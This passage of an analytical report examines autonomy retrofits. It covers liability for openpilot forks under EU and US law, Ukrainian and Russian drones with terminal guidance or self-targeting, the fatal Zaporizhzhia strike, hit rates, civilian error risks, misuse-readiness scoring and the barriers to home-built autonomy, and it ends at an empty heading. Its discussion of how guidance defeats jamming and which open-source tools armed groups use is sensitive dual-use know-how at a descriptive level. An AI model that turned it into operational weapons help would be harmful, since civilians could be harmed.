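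The others found gaps in that protection. Michael Overly pointed out that a licence binds only people who accept it, so a stranger hit by the car could still sue the developer for negligence. Heather Meeker, an open-source specialist who broadly agreed that users take the risk, noted that someone who gives away light bulbs can still be liable if they explode and injure people. That kind of liability depends on whether the code is a product, and Larry Coben, a product liability lawyer, said he did not know whether it is.

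The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and holds its maker liable for damage from a defect without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so kits already in cars stay under the old rules. The directive also counts digital manufacturing files as products (Product Law Perspective, 2026), so files for 3D-printing a part of a home-built device could qualify if somebody supplied them commercially.

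The directive has two exceptions for open-source developers. Under its recitals, as reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, "mere source code" is information and not a product. To protect innovation and research, the directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. But supplying software without charge can still count as commercial activity if users provide personal data in exchange, according to a chart of the directive by IAPP (2024), the professional association for privacy specialists.

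That matters for openpilot because its users upload recordings. The directive allows for data used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, but training a driving model seems to go further. Video of other people's faces and number plates is personal data. The free program may therefore fall under the directive on its own, even for someone who never bought a device. No court has ruled on this, and heise online's *Software providers beware* reports that lawyers are still debating how far the exemption reaches.

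A company that builds free software into a product it sells cannot use the exemption and is liable for defects in that software, though the volunteers who wrote it are not. For example, a firm selling survey boats that run ArduPilot would be liable for defects in ArduPilot. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, which should help when the evidence of what caused a crash is in a device's logs.

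The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is only partly relevant to modified vehicles. It will require makers of connected products to fix security flaws, with most duties starting in December 2027. It exempts non-commercial open-source projects and places only light duties on foundations that support them. It excludes products covered by vehicle safety approval, which may or may not include retrofit kits, but it covers hobby drones with no aviation certificate. The Act concerns attacks on software, so a program that fails to detect a parked lorry would not breach it.

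The AI Act leaves vehicles and drones largely to their own sectors' legislation and also exempts many free and open-source systems. Its detailed requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to a neural network that steers a car, even though such a network is hardly low-risk.

### Who could receive an order to fix it

Responsibility is fairly clear when comma.ai's official software runs on comma.ai's device. NHTSA could press the company to recall its equipment, and the company could probably comply with an update, as Tesla did when it recalled about two million cars over Autopilot in December 2023. If no update solved the problem, refunding about 30,000 devices at $999 would cost roughly $30 million. The carmaker would be responsible only if its own equipment was at fault, such as a factory radar that openpilot relied on. In Europe, a person injured by a newly sold device could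 claim compensation from comma.ai and possibly from the importer.

A fork on the same device is a much harder case. IT之家 reports that NHTSA's defects office believes some of the five crashes, including at least one of the fatal ones, may involve forks. If software alone counts as equipment, whoever maintains the fork is its manufacturer and has the duty to recall it. But maintainers may be volunteers working under a username, with no money for a recall and no list of their users. They can publish a corrected version and hope people install it.

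NHTSA would probably turn to comma.ai instead and argue that a device is defective if it lets unsafe software steer a car. Comma.ai could reply that it did not write the code and that its rules forbid weakening the safety checks. NHTSA could answer that in its Tesla investigation it held the company responsible for misuse it should have foreseen, and comma.ai certainly foresees forks, since it publishes rules for them. The obvious remedy would be an update that makes the device refuse unapproved software, but this would also shut out careful developers. The case for the update would be stronger if the evidence showed that forks crash more often, which so far it does not.

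Under the European directive, a person who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it is treated as its manufacturer, but a volunteer who supplies a fork for free would normally be exempt. An injured person might then have a claim only against the driver. Compulsory motor insurance usually pays such claims, so this exemption affects victims less than it affects efforts to make forks safer through liability.

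Whether hardware sold without driving software counts as a motor vehicle accessory depends on what the seller intended it for. A board that has connectors for particular car models and is advertised for steering them is an accessory even if it ships with no software. NHTSA could order its maker to correct a fault in the board, such as failing to release control when the driver brakes, but would struggle to hold the maker responsible for a program the owner downloaded from someone else. NHTSA's authority does not cover ordinary phones and computers, so when an enthusiast runs openpilot on a phone, the phone's manufacturer has no duty to act.

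If NHTSA issued an order against a publisher that had released code but had nothing on sale, as was the case with comma.ai in December 2016, the order would rest on the untested propositions that free code is equipment and that the Constitution allows the government to treat it that way. Even if NHTSA won, the remedies would fit badly. There would be no price to refund, and the agency has no way of knowing who has a copy. The publisher could correct the main version for future downloads, but existing copies and forks would keep the old code until someone chose to update them.

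## Civilian drones converted for war, and the guidance modules added to them

Comma.ai says about 30,000 cars have one of its devices. Ukrainian factories and workshops built several million small drones in 2025, many based on designs that began as hobby equipment. Road and aviation regulators have no authority over how soldiers modify these drones.

Most converted drones are less autonomous than a car running openpilot, because a person steers them by radio until they hit something. An added open-source autopilot can fly a drone along a set route, and an added guidance module can steer it automatically towards a target in the last part of its flight, which is called terminal guidance.

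### From racing drones to mass equipment

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter whose operator wears goggles showing the picture from its front camera. According to *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), enthusiasts first flew FPV drones in races and aerobatic displays, so designers put agility ahead of ease of flying. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer with a Ukrainian FPV team. Its drones each carried an explosive charge and flew once. They had no compass or satellite receiver, so they could not follow a route on their own, and the pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and a colleague's spoken directions.

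Ukrainian soldiers also fly consumer drones such as the Chinese-made DJI Mavic, which stabilises itself and is much easier to handle than an FPV drone. They have no influence over how DJI develops the Mavic, whereas local firms design and refine many of the FPV drones, as CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* points out.

The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian output at about 5,000 drones in 2022, from seven companies, and at 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, from more than 500 companies. It calls this an increase of 900 per cent, but its output figures imply a 900-fold increase. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, gives a lower estimate for Ukraine in 2025, close to three million FPV drones, and puts Russian output at about two million.

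The figures for 2026 are higher and less precise. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the president's July claim that the country now makes 10 million drones annually and aims for 20 million. That total may include types other than FPV drones. In October the defence ministry announced that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) covers this announcement, but the ministry's numbers are for purchases rather than production, and 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270%.

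Russia's drone industry grew partly from similar beginnings. Civilian engineers and volunteers developed the Molniya, a cheap drone shaped like a model aeroplane, at what CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* calls the "garage" level. The Russian state then paid to standardise and mass-produce the designs that proved effective at the front.

Small drones now cause around 80% of all battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026). Jajcay thought 60 to 70% for drones of all kinds was probably about right in mid-2025. Neither figure measures how many of these casualties are due to software, and most are probably due to the large number of cheap drones flown by people.

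### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at several air bases deep inside Russia. It had smuggled small armed drones into the country in lorries, parked the lorries near the bases and launched the drones remotely. According to Air Data News, 117 drones took part.

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) identifies the autopilot as ArduPilot from images released the same day. ArduPilot's ordinary functions kept the drones stable and let their operators enter a route to the airfield in advance, so the drones depended less on a continuous radio signal. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) also credits ArduPilot with the navigation.

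SBU officers spent 18 months on intelligence, smuggling and planning, and marked in advance the parts of each aircraft that the drones should hit. During the attack, operators in Ukraine steered the drones using live video. CEPA stresses that planning and deception mattered more than advanced hardware.

Chatham House also mentions reports that the SBU had trained image-recognition software on old Russian aircraft in museums. CEPA says such software may have guided the drones at the end of their flight but knows of no direct evidence that it did. ArduPilot cannot recognise an aircraft, so any recognition would have come from a separate program. 404 Media's headline, *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*, is therefore accurate about the flying but not necessarily about the aiming. The SBU could probably also have used PX4 or a commercial autopilot, so ArduPilot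 saved it work but was probably not essential to the attack.

The damage from Operation Spiderweb is disputed. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, a third of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. It estimated the losses at more than $7 billion, which Russia called exaggerated, CBS News (2025) reports. A senior NATO official quoted in Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft* (2025) largely supported the SBU's count of aircraft hit. US officials gave Reuters about half that number, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collects what analysts could see in satellite images and the drones' video.

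| Source | Aircraft hit | Of which destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 | No separate figure |
| NATO official, in Meduza | 40 | At least 10 to 13 |
| US officials, in bne IntelliNews | About 20 | 10 or 11 |
| Analysts, in The Insider | Up to 23, from drone video | 15, from satellite images |
| CEPA | At least 22 | At least 12 |

Outside estimates of the number of aircraft destroyed are fairly close, between 10 and 15. They differ mostly on damaged aircraft, since a hole in a wing is harder to see from space than a burnt-out bomber. CEPA counts 12 aircraft destroyed, of which 11 were bombers, about a tenth of the roughly 110 that Russia had of those two types when the full-scale war began.

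The value of the damage is harder still to assess. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reports that a source told the BBC the damage came to $2 billion, less than a third of the SBU's figure. Russia no longer makes any of these aircraft, so they have no replacement price, and any valuation depends on the valuer's assumptions.

If 117 drones hit between 20 and 41 aircraft, there was one damaged aircraft for every three to six drones. This ratio is only a rough indication of accuracy, because several drones may have struck the same aircraft. The targets were also large, parked and almost undefended that day.

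### Why jamming created a demand for terminal guidance

An FPV drone needs two radio links, one carrying video to the pilot and one carrying commands back. A jammer transmits strong noise on the same frequencies. If either signal is lost, the drone keeps moving with nobody steering it.

Jajcay recorded that enemy jamming caused 31% of his team's sorties to fail. Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about caused about 3% more to fail, and interference from other drones at least another 3%. Pilots could also lose the link without jamming, when hills or buildings blocked the signal to a drone descending towards its target. They sometimes aimed the drone while they still had control and hoped it would coast into the target.

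The link is therefore weakest when accuracy matters most. According to CSIS, soldiers often protect a valuable vehicle with a portable jammer that covers a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres per second crosses 250 metres in ten seconds. If onboard software can steer for those ten seconds, the jammer has much less effect.

Even when the link works, CSIS reports that the picture can reach the pilot two to three seconds late. A lorry travelling at 36 km/h moves 20 to 30 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the lorry has already left. A computer on the drone gets the image almost at once.

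Terminal guidance is one of several ways to counter jamming. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, but Jajcay reports that drones with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as radio-controlled ones, and that the cable can snag. A drone can also fly to stored coordinates without any link, but that does not help against a moving target, and jammers disrupt satellite navigation as well.

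There is also demand because pilots have become prime targets and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that they aim to take people out of direct combat. Software that needs less of a pilot's attention serves that aim with or without jamming.

### Who chooses the target

News reports use "AI drone" for machines that differ greatly in what a person still decides. The most useful distinction is whether a person or software chooses the target. The table uses "piloted" for a drone that a person steers throughout, "guided" for one that finishes the flight by itself after a person has picked the target, and "self-targeting" for one whose software picks the target.

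| | Who picks the target | Who steers at the end | Effect of losing the radio link near the target | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | A person | A person | The drone usually misses | Up to the moment of impact |
| Guided | A person | Software | The drone can continue | On confirming the target, shortly before impact |
| Self-targeting | Software | Software | None, since it may have no link | Before the flight, on choosing an area and types of object |

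The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A self-targeting drone meets this definition, but a guided drone does not, however sophisticated its tracking. Like the SAE levels, these categories do not rank quality, and a self-targeting drone may well be less accurate than one with a good pilot.

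In real systems, it is not always clear whether a person or the software chose the target. The software on a guided drone might lose sight of the vehicle a person selected and attack a similar one beside it. Recognition software can also highlight objects on the screen, which the pilot then accepts or rejects. The pilot formally decides, but a tired pilot with only a few seconds may accept whatever the software suggests.

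The definition also doesn't specify how much people decide beforehand. An operator might order a self-targeting drone to attack any tank in a square kilometre, or only the fuel tanks at one address. Software picks the specific target in both cases, but in the second a person has already made almost all of the choice.

In March 2025 CSIS concluded that autonomous weapons in this sense were not yet on the battlefield, and that in Ukraine people still decided whether to attack. An unconfirmed claim published in June 2026 has since made that conclusion doubtful. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the claim that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

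CSIS now considers it likely that Russia's V2U drone has already operated in combat as a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found computers capable of running recognition software, but no equipment through which an operator could have controlled the drones. Ukrainian accounts of the drones in action, including their choice of targets, also suggest that they were autonomous.

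### Guidance added to ordinary drones, and to a ground robot

Guidance for a small drone usually comes as a separate module, a compact computer with its own software and sometimes its own camera. Several Ukrainian companies sell only the module, not the aircraft. These modules are autonomy retrofits in the strict sense, and they are installed by the thousand. CSIS found that the developers rely heavily on open-source programs for interpreting images, because an expendable drone does not justify expensive custom software. At least one developer also uses ArduPilot.

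In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with autonomous functions, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Under a later $100 million contract, Lorenz Meier's company Auterion is to add guidance to 50,000 Shrike drones made by the Ukrainian firm SkyFall, according to *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. The guidance lets a drone track and hit a target after jamming has cut off its satellite navigation or radio link.

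The contract works out at $2,000 per drone, which may cover the aircraft as well as the guidance. If annual output is 10 million drones, 50,000 would again be about 0.5% of it. Other suppliers also fit guidance, so the true share of drones with guidance is higher, but piloted drones are probably still the great majority.

Guidance may also be getting cheaper. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, a Ukrainian drone in the $500 class with AI terminal guidance. It reportedly hit Russian supplies 110 kilometres away. A year earlier, Jajcay put the cost of a sortie with an ordinary piloted drone at about $500. If both prices are right, guidance now adds little to the cost of a drone. The reported strike is evidence only of range, because a hit rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many drones missed.

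Retrofits for ground vehicles are less advanced. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. People steered every machine remotely, so the operation involved no autonomy in the sense used here.

In late August 2026, soldiers from Ukraine's 429th Achilles brigade used TerMIT ground robots fitted with an add-on navigation module called AI KIT, the first reported use of such a kit on a ground robot in combat. The route took 17 hours, and the details appeared only in December. The manufacturer, Tencore, told the news site Militarnyi that this was the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground platforms, but nobody else appears to have checked that claim.

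According to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), when the robot is off-road, the module looks for a passable route or for tracks left by other vehicles. It judges an obstacle by its size and nature, without needing to identify it as a fallen tree or a wrecked car. If the way is blocked, the robot follows a preset rule.

Like a self-driving car, the robot must perceive its surroundings to move, but it does not choose a target. Ukrainian troops use TerMIT robots to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded, and a robot that can find its own way is as useful for these tasks as for fighting.

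Tencore says it is still working on letting the robots continue without an operator, communications or satellite navigation, and that most missions its customers ask for require this. So "AI-controlled" seems to mean that software did much of the driving while a person remained available. The 17 hours are hard to interpret without knowing the distance covered or how often a person took over.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

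On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, died, as did Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, gives the fullest account. Ukrainian investigators and commanders said that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that its software then chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) gives the same story in brief, but its headline leaves out people's role in choosing the petrol station.

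Investigators found small commercial computers made by Nvidia, but no radio antennas, in wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The data on the computer from the 6 July attack were not encrypted. Officials said the data included terrain images, which let the drone recognise landmarks and stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

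There is good evidence that nobody was piloting the drone. It had no antenna, and DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that it flew in a wave of about six drones, none of which was transmitting. Three days earlier, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had described another Molniya that carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna.

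A missing antenna does not show that software chose the target, because a drone can fly to stored coordinates without a radio link. DroneXL slightly overstates the case in arguing that such a drone would have no use for a powerful computer, because matching camera images to stored terrain also takes computing power, and the terrain images were on the same machine. The most important evidence is therefore the code that lists types of target.

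Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Officials showed reporters two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model of the computers inside from the reporters' photographs. The company said it sells the product to students, developers and startups but not in Russia, though resellers offer it widely. The claims about the code rest on the word of Ukrainian officials, who want foreign governments to take the threat seriously. They may well be right, but their case would be much stronger if they published the code or let neutral specialists inspect it.

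The drone hit a wall before it reached the petrol station. Even if the officials have described its code correctly, the software may have picked out a tank from a distance, or it may still have been looking for one. Only a record of the flight would show which, because the code shows only what the drone was able to do. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone more cautiously, as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects."

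So the drone almost certainly had no pilot, and it probably carried software that could select an object at the petrol station. It is not known whether the drone had selected anything before it crashed. Either way, the three people killed were not its target. They died because the drone could not steer around a building and because somebody had sent it to a petrol station in a city.

That decision was part of a wider campaign. The city's acting mayor said drones had hit petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days up to 27 July, killing four people. Ukrainian air-defence officials believe Russia has been testing its autonomous drones on pumps and propane tanks since May, but do not know why it chose such targets. It is unclear how many of the 54 attacks involved self-targeting software.

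Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. There may have been earlier cases, since the think tank's own report on Russia states that Russian forces have kept deploying the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties".

Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems as well, as Kramer notes, citing an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, its recently dismissed defence minister.

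### How often the drones hit

CSIS's report on Ukraine found that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, which is the most quoted figure for the value of guidance. The report describes this as making success three to four times more likely, but its own numbers imply that success becomes 3.5 to 8 times as likely.

CSIS based the report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Manufacturers have an interest in a high figure, and officers may recall successes more readily than failures. The report defines success as coming within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not necessarily hitting a particular point on it.

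Other estimates come from people who flew without guidance.

| Estimate | Type of drone | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, most missions, according to operators | Piloted | 10 to 15% |
| CSIS, highly skilled operators | Piloted | 30 to 50% |
| Jajcay, sorties flown | Piloted | 43% |
| Jajcay, including missions the team had to decline | Piloted | 20 to 30% |
| CSIS, with autonomous navigation | Guided | 70 to 80% |

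Jajcay's count is the only one in the table that comes from a single team's own records. It also uses a stricter test, in which the drone had to reach the intended target, identify it correctly, hit it and explode. In another 10% or so of sorties, the drone hit the target but the charge did not go off.

His breakdown allows a rough check of the guidance claim. Radio problems (enemy jamming, Ukrainian jamming and interference) ended about 37% of his team's sorties. The team hit its target in 43% of all sorties, or 68% of the remaining 63% (43 ÷ 63). If guidance had removed every radio failure and changed nothing else, the team might have reached about that rate, which is close to the CSIS range.

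The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for an average team. If 10 to 15% of its drones succeed and it loses the same share to radio problems, removing those problems would raise its success rate to between 16 and 24%. To reach 70%, guidance would also have to correct most of the pilots' mistakes. It may correct many of them, since software can hold a moving target steady in the picture better than a beginner can. But it can't fix a flat battery or a faulty charge, or help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found the target.

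A success rate of 70 to 80% is plausible for good teams in good conditions, but probably too high as an average across an army. The difference matters because a guided drone that costs four times as much as an ordinary one has to succeed more than four times as often to be cheaper per hit. At the Vyriy's reported price, even a small improvement in the success rate would justify the guidance.

National totals allow another rough comparison. Ukraine's defence ministry recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). That is equal to 18% of Ukraine's FPV output if it made 4.5 million drones, or 27% if it made three million, the two estimates available. Counting bombs dropped by reusable drones inflates this rate, while drones still in storage and strikes that nobody filmed lower it. Still, the rate is much closer to the estimates for piloted drones than to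 70%, as one would expect if few drones had guidance.

These rates apply only to short-range drones. According to CEPA, the Royal United Services Institute found that fewer than 10% of munitions in Ukraine's long-range strikes reached a target. Those drones fly for hours through air defences, so their failure rate does not show how well a guidance module works over the last few hundred metres.

Even a hit is not always useful. Most of Jajcay's sorties attacked targets that another weapon, usually a mortar, had already struck. Fewer than one in ten of his team's sorties carried out a precision strike that no other weapon could have made.

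An army could easily run a proper comparison of guided and unguided drones. The same teams would fly both types against the same kinds of target, with the type chosen at random for each sortie, and count every launch. Ukraine may have such data, but no results are public.

### Errors against civilians

All the rates above measure how often a drone reached what its operator wanted to hit. No army or manufacturer has published a figure for how often guided or self-targeting drones hit something that nobody should have attacked.

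A high success rate does not imply a low rate of such errors. In an invented example, a self-targeting drone searches an area containing one military vehicle and 50 civilian ones. Its software recognises a military vehicle 90% of the time and mistakes a civilian one for a military one 1% of the time. On average it would flag 0.9 military vehicles and 0.5 civilian ones, so more than a third of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. If the area held equal numbers of both, the civilian share would be about 1%. Software that is fairly safe on an empty stretch of front could therefore be dangerous in a town.

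Appearance is also a poor guide to who may be attacked. One Ukrainian recognition module that CSIS describes can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. This has a military use because soldiers near the front often travel in ordinary vehicles. But a camera cannot show whether a van carries soldiers or a family leaving town. A person who has followed the van for several minutes may know.

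Mistakes by self-targeting drones are especially hard to count. Ukraine can catalogue hundreds of thousands of strikes because piloted drones send back video. A drone with no transmitter sends back no video, and the explosion usually destroys its computer. The Zaporizhzhia case became known because the data were unencrypted and some of the other drones had failed to explode. According to CSIS, Ukraine encrypts the software on its own drones to stop Russia from copying it. This would also make it harder for outsiders to investigate a mistake.

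Keeping a person in control of a drone prevents some mistakes, but it does not protect civilians from a pilot who intends to kill them. FPV pilots can see what their drones are about to hit, yet Russian pilots have struck civilians so often in southern Ukraine that the practice is known as a "human safari". The Institute for the Study of War reports that a United Nations inquiry concluded these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

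The International Red Cross and human rights groups object to weapons that choose targets without a person, because the software would in effect be interpreting the laws of war. Some experts reply that a weapon that can recognise what is in front of it should be safer than a shell or an unguided bomb, which hits whoever is there. That could be true of a drone that breaks off its attack when it recognises civilians. The drones in Zaporizhzhia appear to have had software for finding propane tanks, but there is no evidence that it could also make them turn away from people.

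## How much skill, money and testing a retrofit still needs

Most people who use a retrofit, from comma.ai's customers to soldiers at the front, received one that others had already designed, debugged and tested. Someone who starts from a free download has to do more of that work.

In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, write that home-made mobile weapons using open-source software and shop-bought components are "within the reach of any motivated individual or group". But they also warn that open work can be hard to reuse, even for experts, if nobody has tested and documented it properly.

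### Misuse-readiness

Righetti and Boulanin call published work more "misuse ready" the less extra effort and expertise someone needs to use it for harm. Misuse-readiness depends on how mature the work is, the form in which its developers release it, and how much a user has to know.

A theoretical paper on steering scores low because a reader would have to write and debug a program to use it, while a finished package with a manual scores high. Access also depends on the form of release. Anyone can copy a public code repository, but a compiled library may expose only a few functions, and a journal article may be behind a paywall. Work written for other researchers also takes more knowledge to use than work written for the public.

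ArduPilot has had 17 years of development, is free, and has manuals that assume little background. This helps only with tasks the software already performs. It can fly a stored route for a surveyor or a soldier, but it cannot recognise a target. Openpilot is also mature, free and well documented, but it only follows lanes, so it is much less useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

Low cost doesn't guarantee misuse-readiness either. Gao and colleagues retrained openpilot cheaply, but they are researchers who already knew how to do it.

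Righetti and Boulanin describe several ways openness can lead to harm. Free software can let a state or an armed group build a robot that it could not have built alone, or add visual navigation or swarming to a weapon it already has. Their examples include a military version of ROS, a widely used open-source robotics framework, and Ukrainian drone makers' use of Betaflight. They add that military use is not necessarily misuse.

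Attackers could also try to put a back door into code that runs robots. In 2024 it emerged that unknown attackers had tried this with XZ Utils, a program distributed with Linux. Shared data adds to the risk because an attacker can plant misleading examples in a public dataset. General models that work on many robots add to it too, because they need less engineering before they work on one more.

### Scoring a mapping tool and a surgical robot

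Righetti and Boulanin show a common matrix for comparing risks. The assessor scores the likelihood of misuse and the severity of its consequences from 1 to 3 each, then multiplies the two scores.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 1 | 1 (low) | 2 (low) | 3 (medium) |
| Likelihood 2 | 2 (low) | 4 (medium) | 6 (high) |
| Likelihood 3 | 3 (medium) | 6 (high) | 9 (high) |

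The key printed with the matrix does not quite match the grid. It labels scores of 1 to 3 low, 4 to 6 medium and 6 to 9 high, so a 3 is low in the key but medium in the grid, and a 6 is both medium and high in the key. This matters because the response depends on the band. A low risk may need no action, a medium risk calls for measures to reduce it, and a high risk calls for drastic reduction or avoiding the risk altogether.

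The scores below for a free civil mapping tool that plans survey flights over fields are only illustrative, because Righetti and Boulanin do not score one. The likelihood of misuse is arguably 3, because such tools are mature and easy to get, and their article names "QGround", presumably the ground station QGroundControl, among the software that groups like the Islamic State have misused. The severity might be 2, because a map or flight plan does harm only through what somebody does with it next. The product is 6, which is high in the grid and either medium or high in the key. An assessor who thought armed groups were too small a share of users to justify a 3 would give a likelihood of 2, for a score of 4.

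The open-source controller of a surgical robot has a likelihood of 1, because misusing it requires access to an expensive machine in an operating theatre. A malicious change could kill patients, but only one at a time, so severity might again be 2 and the score 2. Someone who rates any possible death a 3 gets a score of 3, and then the grid and the key disagree as before.

The ranking seems right and fits the article's own comparison, which places drone flight software above a surgical robot because people are more likely to misuse it directly and a machine that moves can do harm on a larger scale. The scores are much less trustworthy, because changing one judgement by a single step moves the mapping tool from "reduce this drastically" to "take some measures". The matrix also scores misuse of the tool rather than the harm that publishing it adds. If five equivalent mapping programs are free,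 withdrawing one changes very little.

### Seven barriers

An "easy" retrofit can mean one that is easy to buy, install or get right. The separate barriers are the need for a usable actuation interface, software, sensing and computing, integration (making the parts work together on one particular machine), testing, reliability, and scale. For recent cars and small quadcopters, the first few barriers have nearly gone.

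Integration is harder than it looks, even for good programmers. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave eight of its researchers a day to make commercial robot dogs fetch a beach ball. The researchers write software for a living but were not robotics experts, and the robots were finished products designed to accept commands. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how four researchers worked with the company's AI model, Claude, and four without it. The team without Claude had not connected a computer to its robot by lunch. Some of the advice they found online was wrong, they had discarded the easiest method too early, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint.

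Testing is expensive for a mathematical reason. Suppose a system fails on one trip in 100. The chance that it completes 100 trips without a failure is still 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so a clean record of that length proves little. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs this many trips without a single failure:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing that a system fails on fewer than one trip in 100 takes about 300 trips without a failure, and showing fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. American roads see roughly 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so showing that a driving system does better would take about 270 million miles without a fatal crash. Strictly, the count restarts after any significant software change. No hobbyist can do this much testing, and no small company can do it before its first sale.

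People who download a mature program benefit from its earlier testing, but only as far as they use it the way earlier users did. Openpilot's record on a Corolla is less relevant to a car model that a volunteer added support for last week, and irrelevant to a lorry.

After tests have found a retrofit's faults, its builders still have to make it reliable. Jajcay's Ukrainian team hit its intended target on 43% of its sorties, although its members flew constantly and received their drones ready-made. An enthusiast can work through one machine's problems, but a manufacturer has to make thousands behave alike and keep them working when a component changes.

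| Platform | Who has added autonomy | Main barrier that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Recent cars | Comma.ai, volunteers who write forks, tens of thousands of owners | Reliability, especially with stopped vehicles, and testing of each fork on each model |
| Older cars | A few enthusiasts, one car at a time | The actuation interface |
| Small drones | Hobbyists, companies, armies | For following a route, very little; for recognising objects, testing and reliability |
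| Boats | Hobbyists and survey companies | Sensing, since the free autopilots cannot tell a swimmer from a buoy |
| Ground robots | Builders of robot mowers, a Ukrainian brigade with a supplier's module, Anthropic's volunteers | Integration, and reliability on rough ground or in precise movements |

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. Old cars and boats appear mostly in hobbyists' own accounts, so there may be more successful projects than anyone has counted. Barriers are lowest for small drones that only have to follow a route or obey a pilot, which are also the kind of machine armed groups have used most.

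### What armed groups and criminals have done

During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters used consumer quadcopters to film their opponents and drop small munitions on them. Righetti and Boulanin write that such groups have misused commercial drones and open-source software for almost a decade.

The practice has since spread well beyond Iraq and Syria. Mexico's army acknowledged in 2024 that bomb-dropping drones flown by drug cartels had killed soldiers. In 2025 the United Nations team that monitors al-Qaida and the Islamic State reported that JNIM, an al-Qaida affiliate in the Sahel, was combining drones with improvised explosives and large numbers of fighters in complex attacks. In August 2025 a Colombian police helicopter came down after a drone attack that officials blamed on dissident FARC guerrillas, and at least 12 officers died. Two months later, Belgian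 prosecutors announced the arrest of three people suspected of planning to attack politicians with a drone carrying an explosive.

Some non-state groups have also used automatic navigation. In January 2018, 13 improvised drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia's defence ministry said that they had flown to stored coordinates by satellite navigation and that the technology must have come from an advanced state. The Pentagon replied that such technology was easy to buy. Each side had an interest in its own account. In Yemen, the Houthi movement has flown long-range drones to fixed targets for years, but with state support. A United Nations panel of experts concluded in 2018 that one of its main drone types was almost identical to an Iranian model.

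There is no good public evidence that a non-state group in any of these cases used terminal guidance, or software that recognised and chose a target. Righetti and Boulanin list autonomous targeting among the abilities that open robotics could improve, but their examples of what armed groups have done involve commercial drones and ground-station software.

That absence is only moderately reassuring, because wreckage seldom preserves the software and police forces seldom publish what they find. It may also reflect less need for guidance rather than technical difficulty, which would be less comforting. Guidance is mainly a response to jamming, and a cartel attacking police who have few jammers can rely on a pilot.

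### What coding agents change

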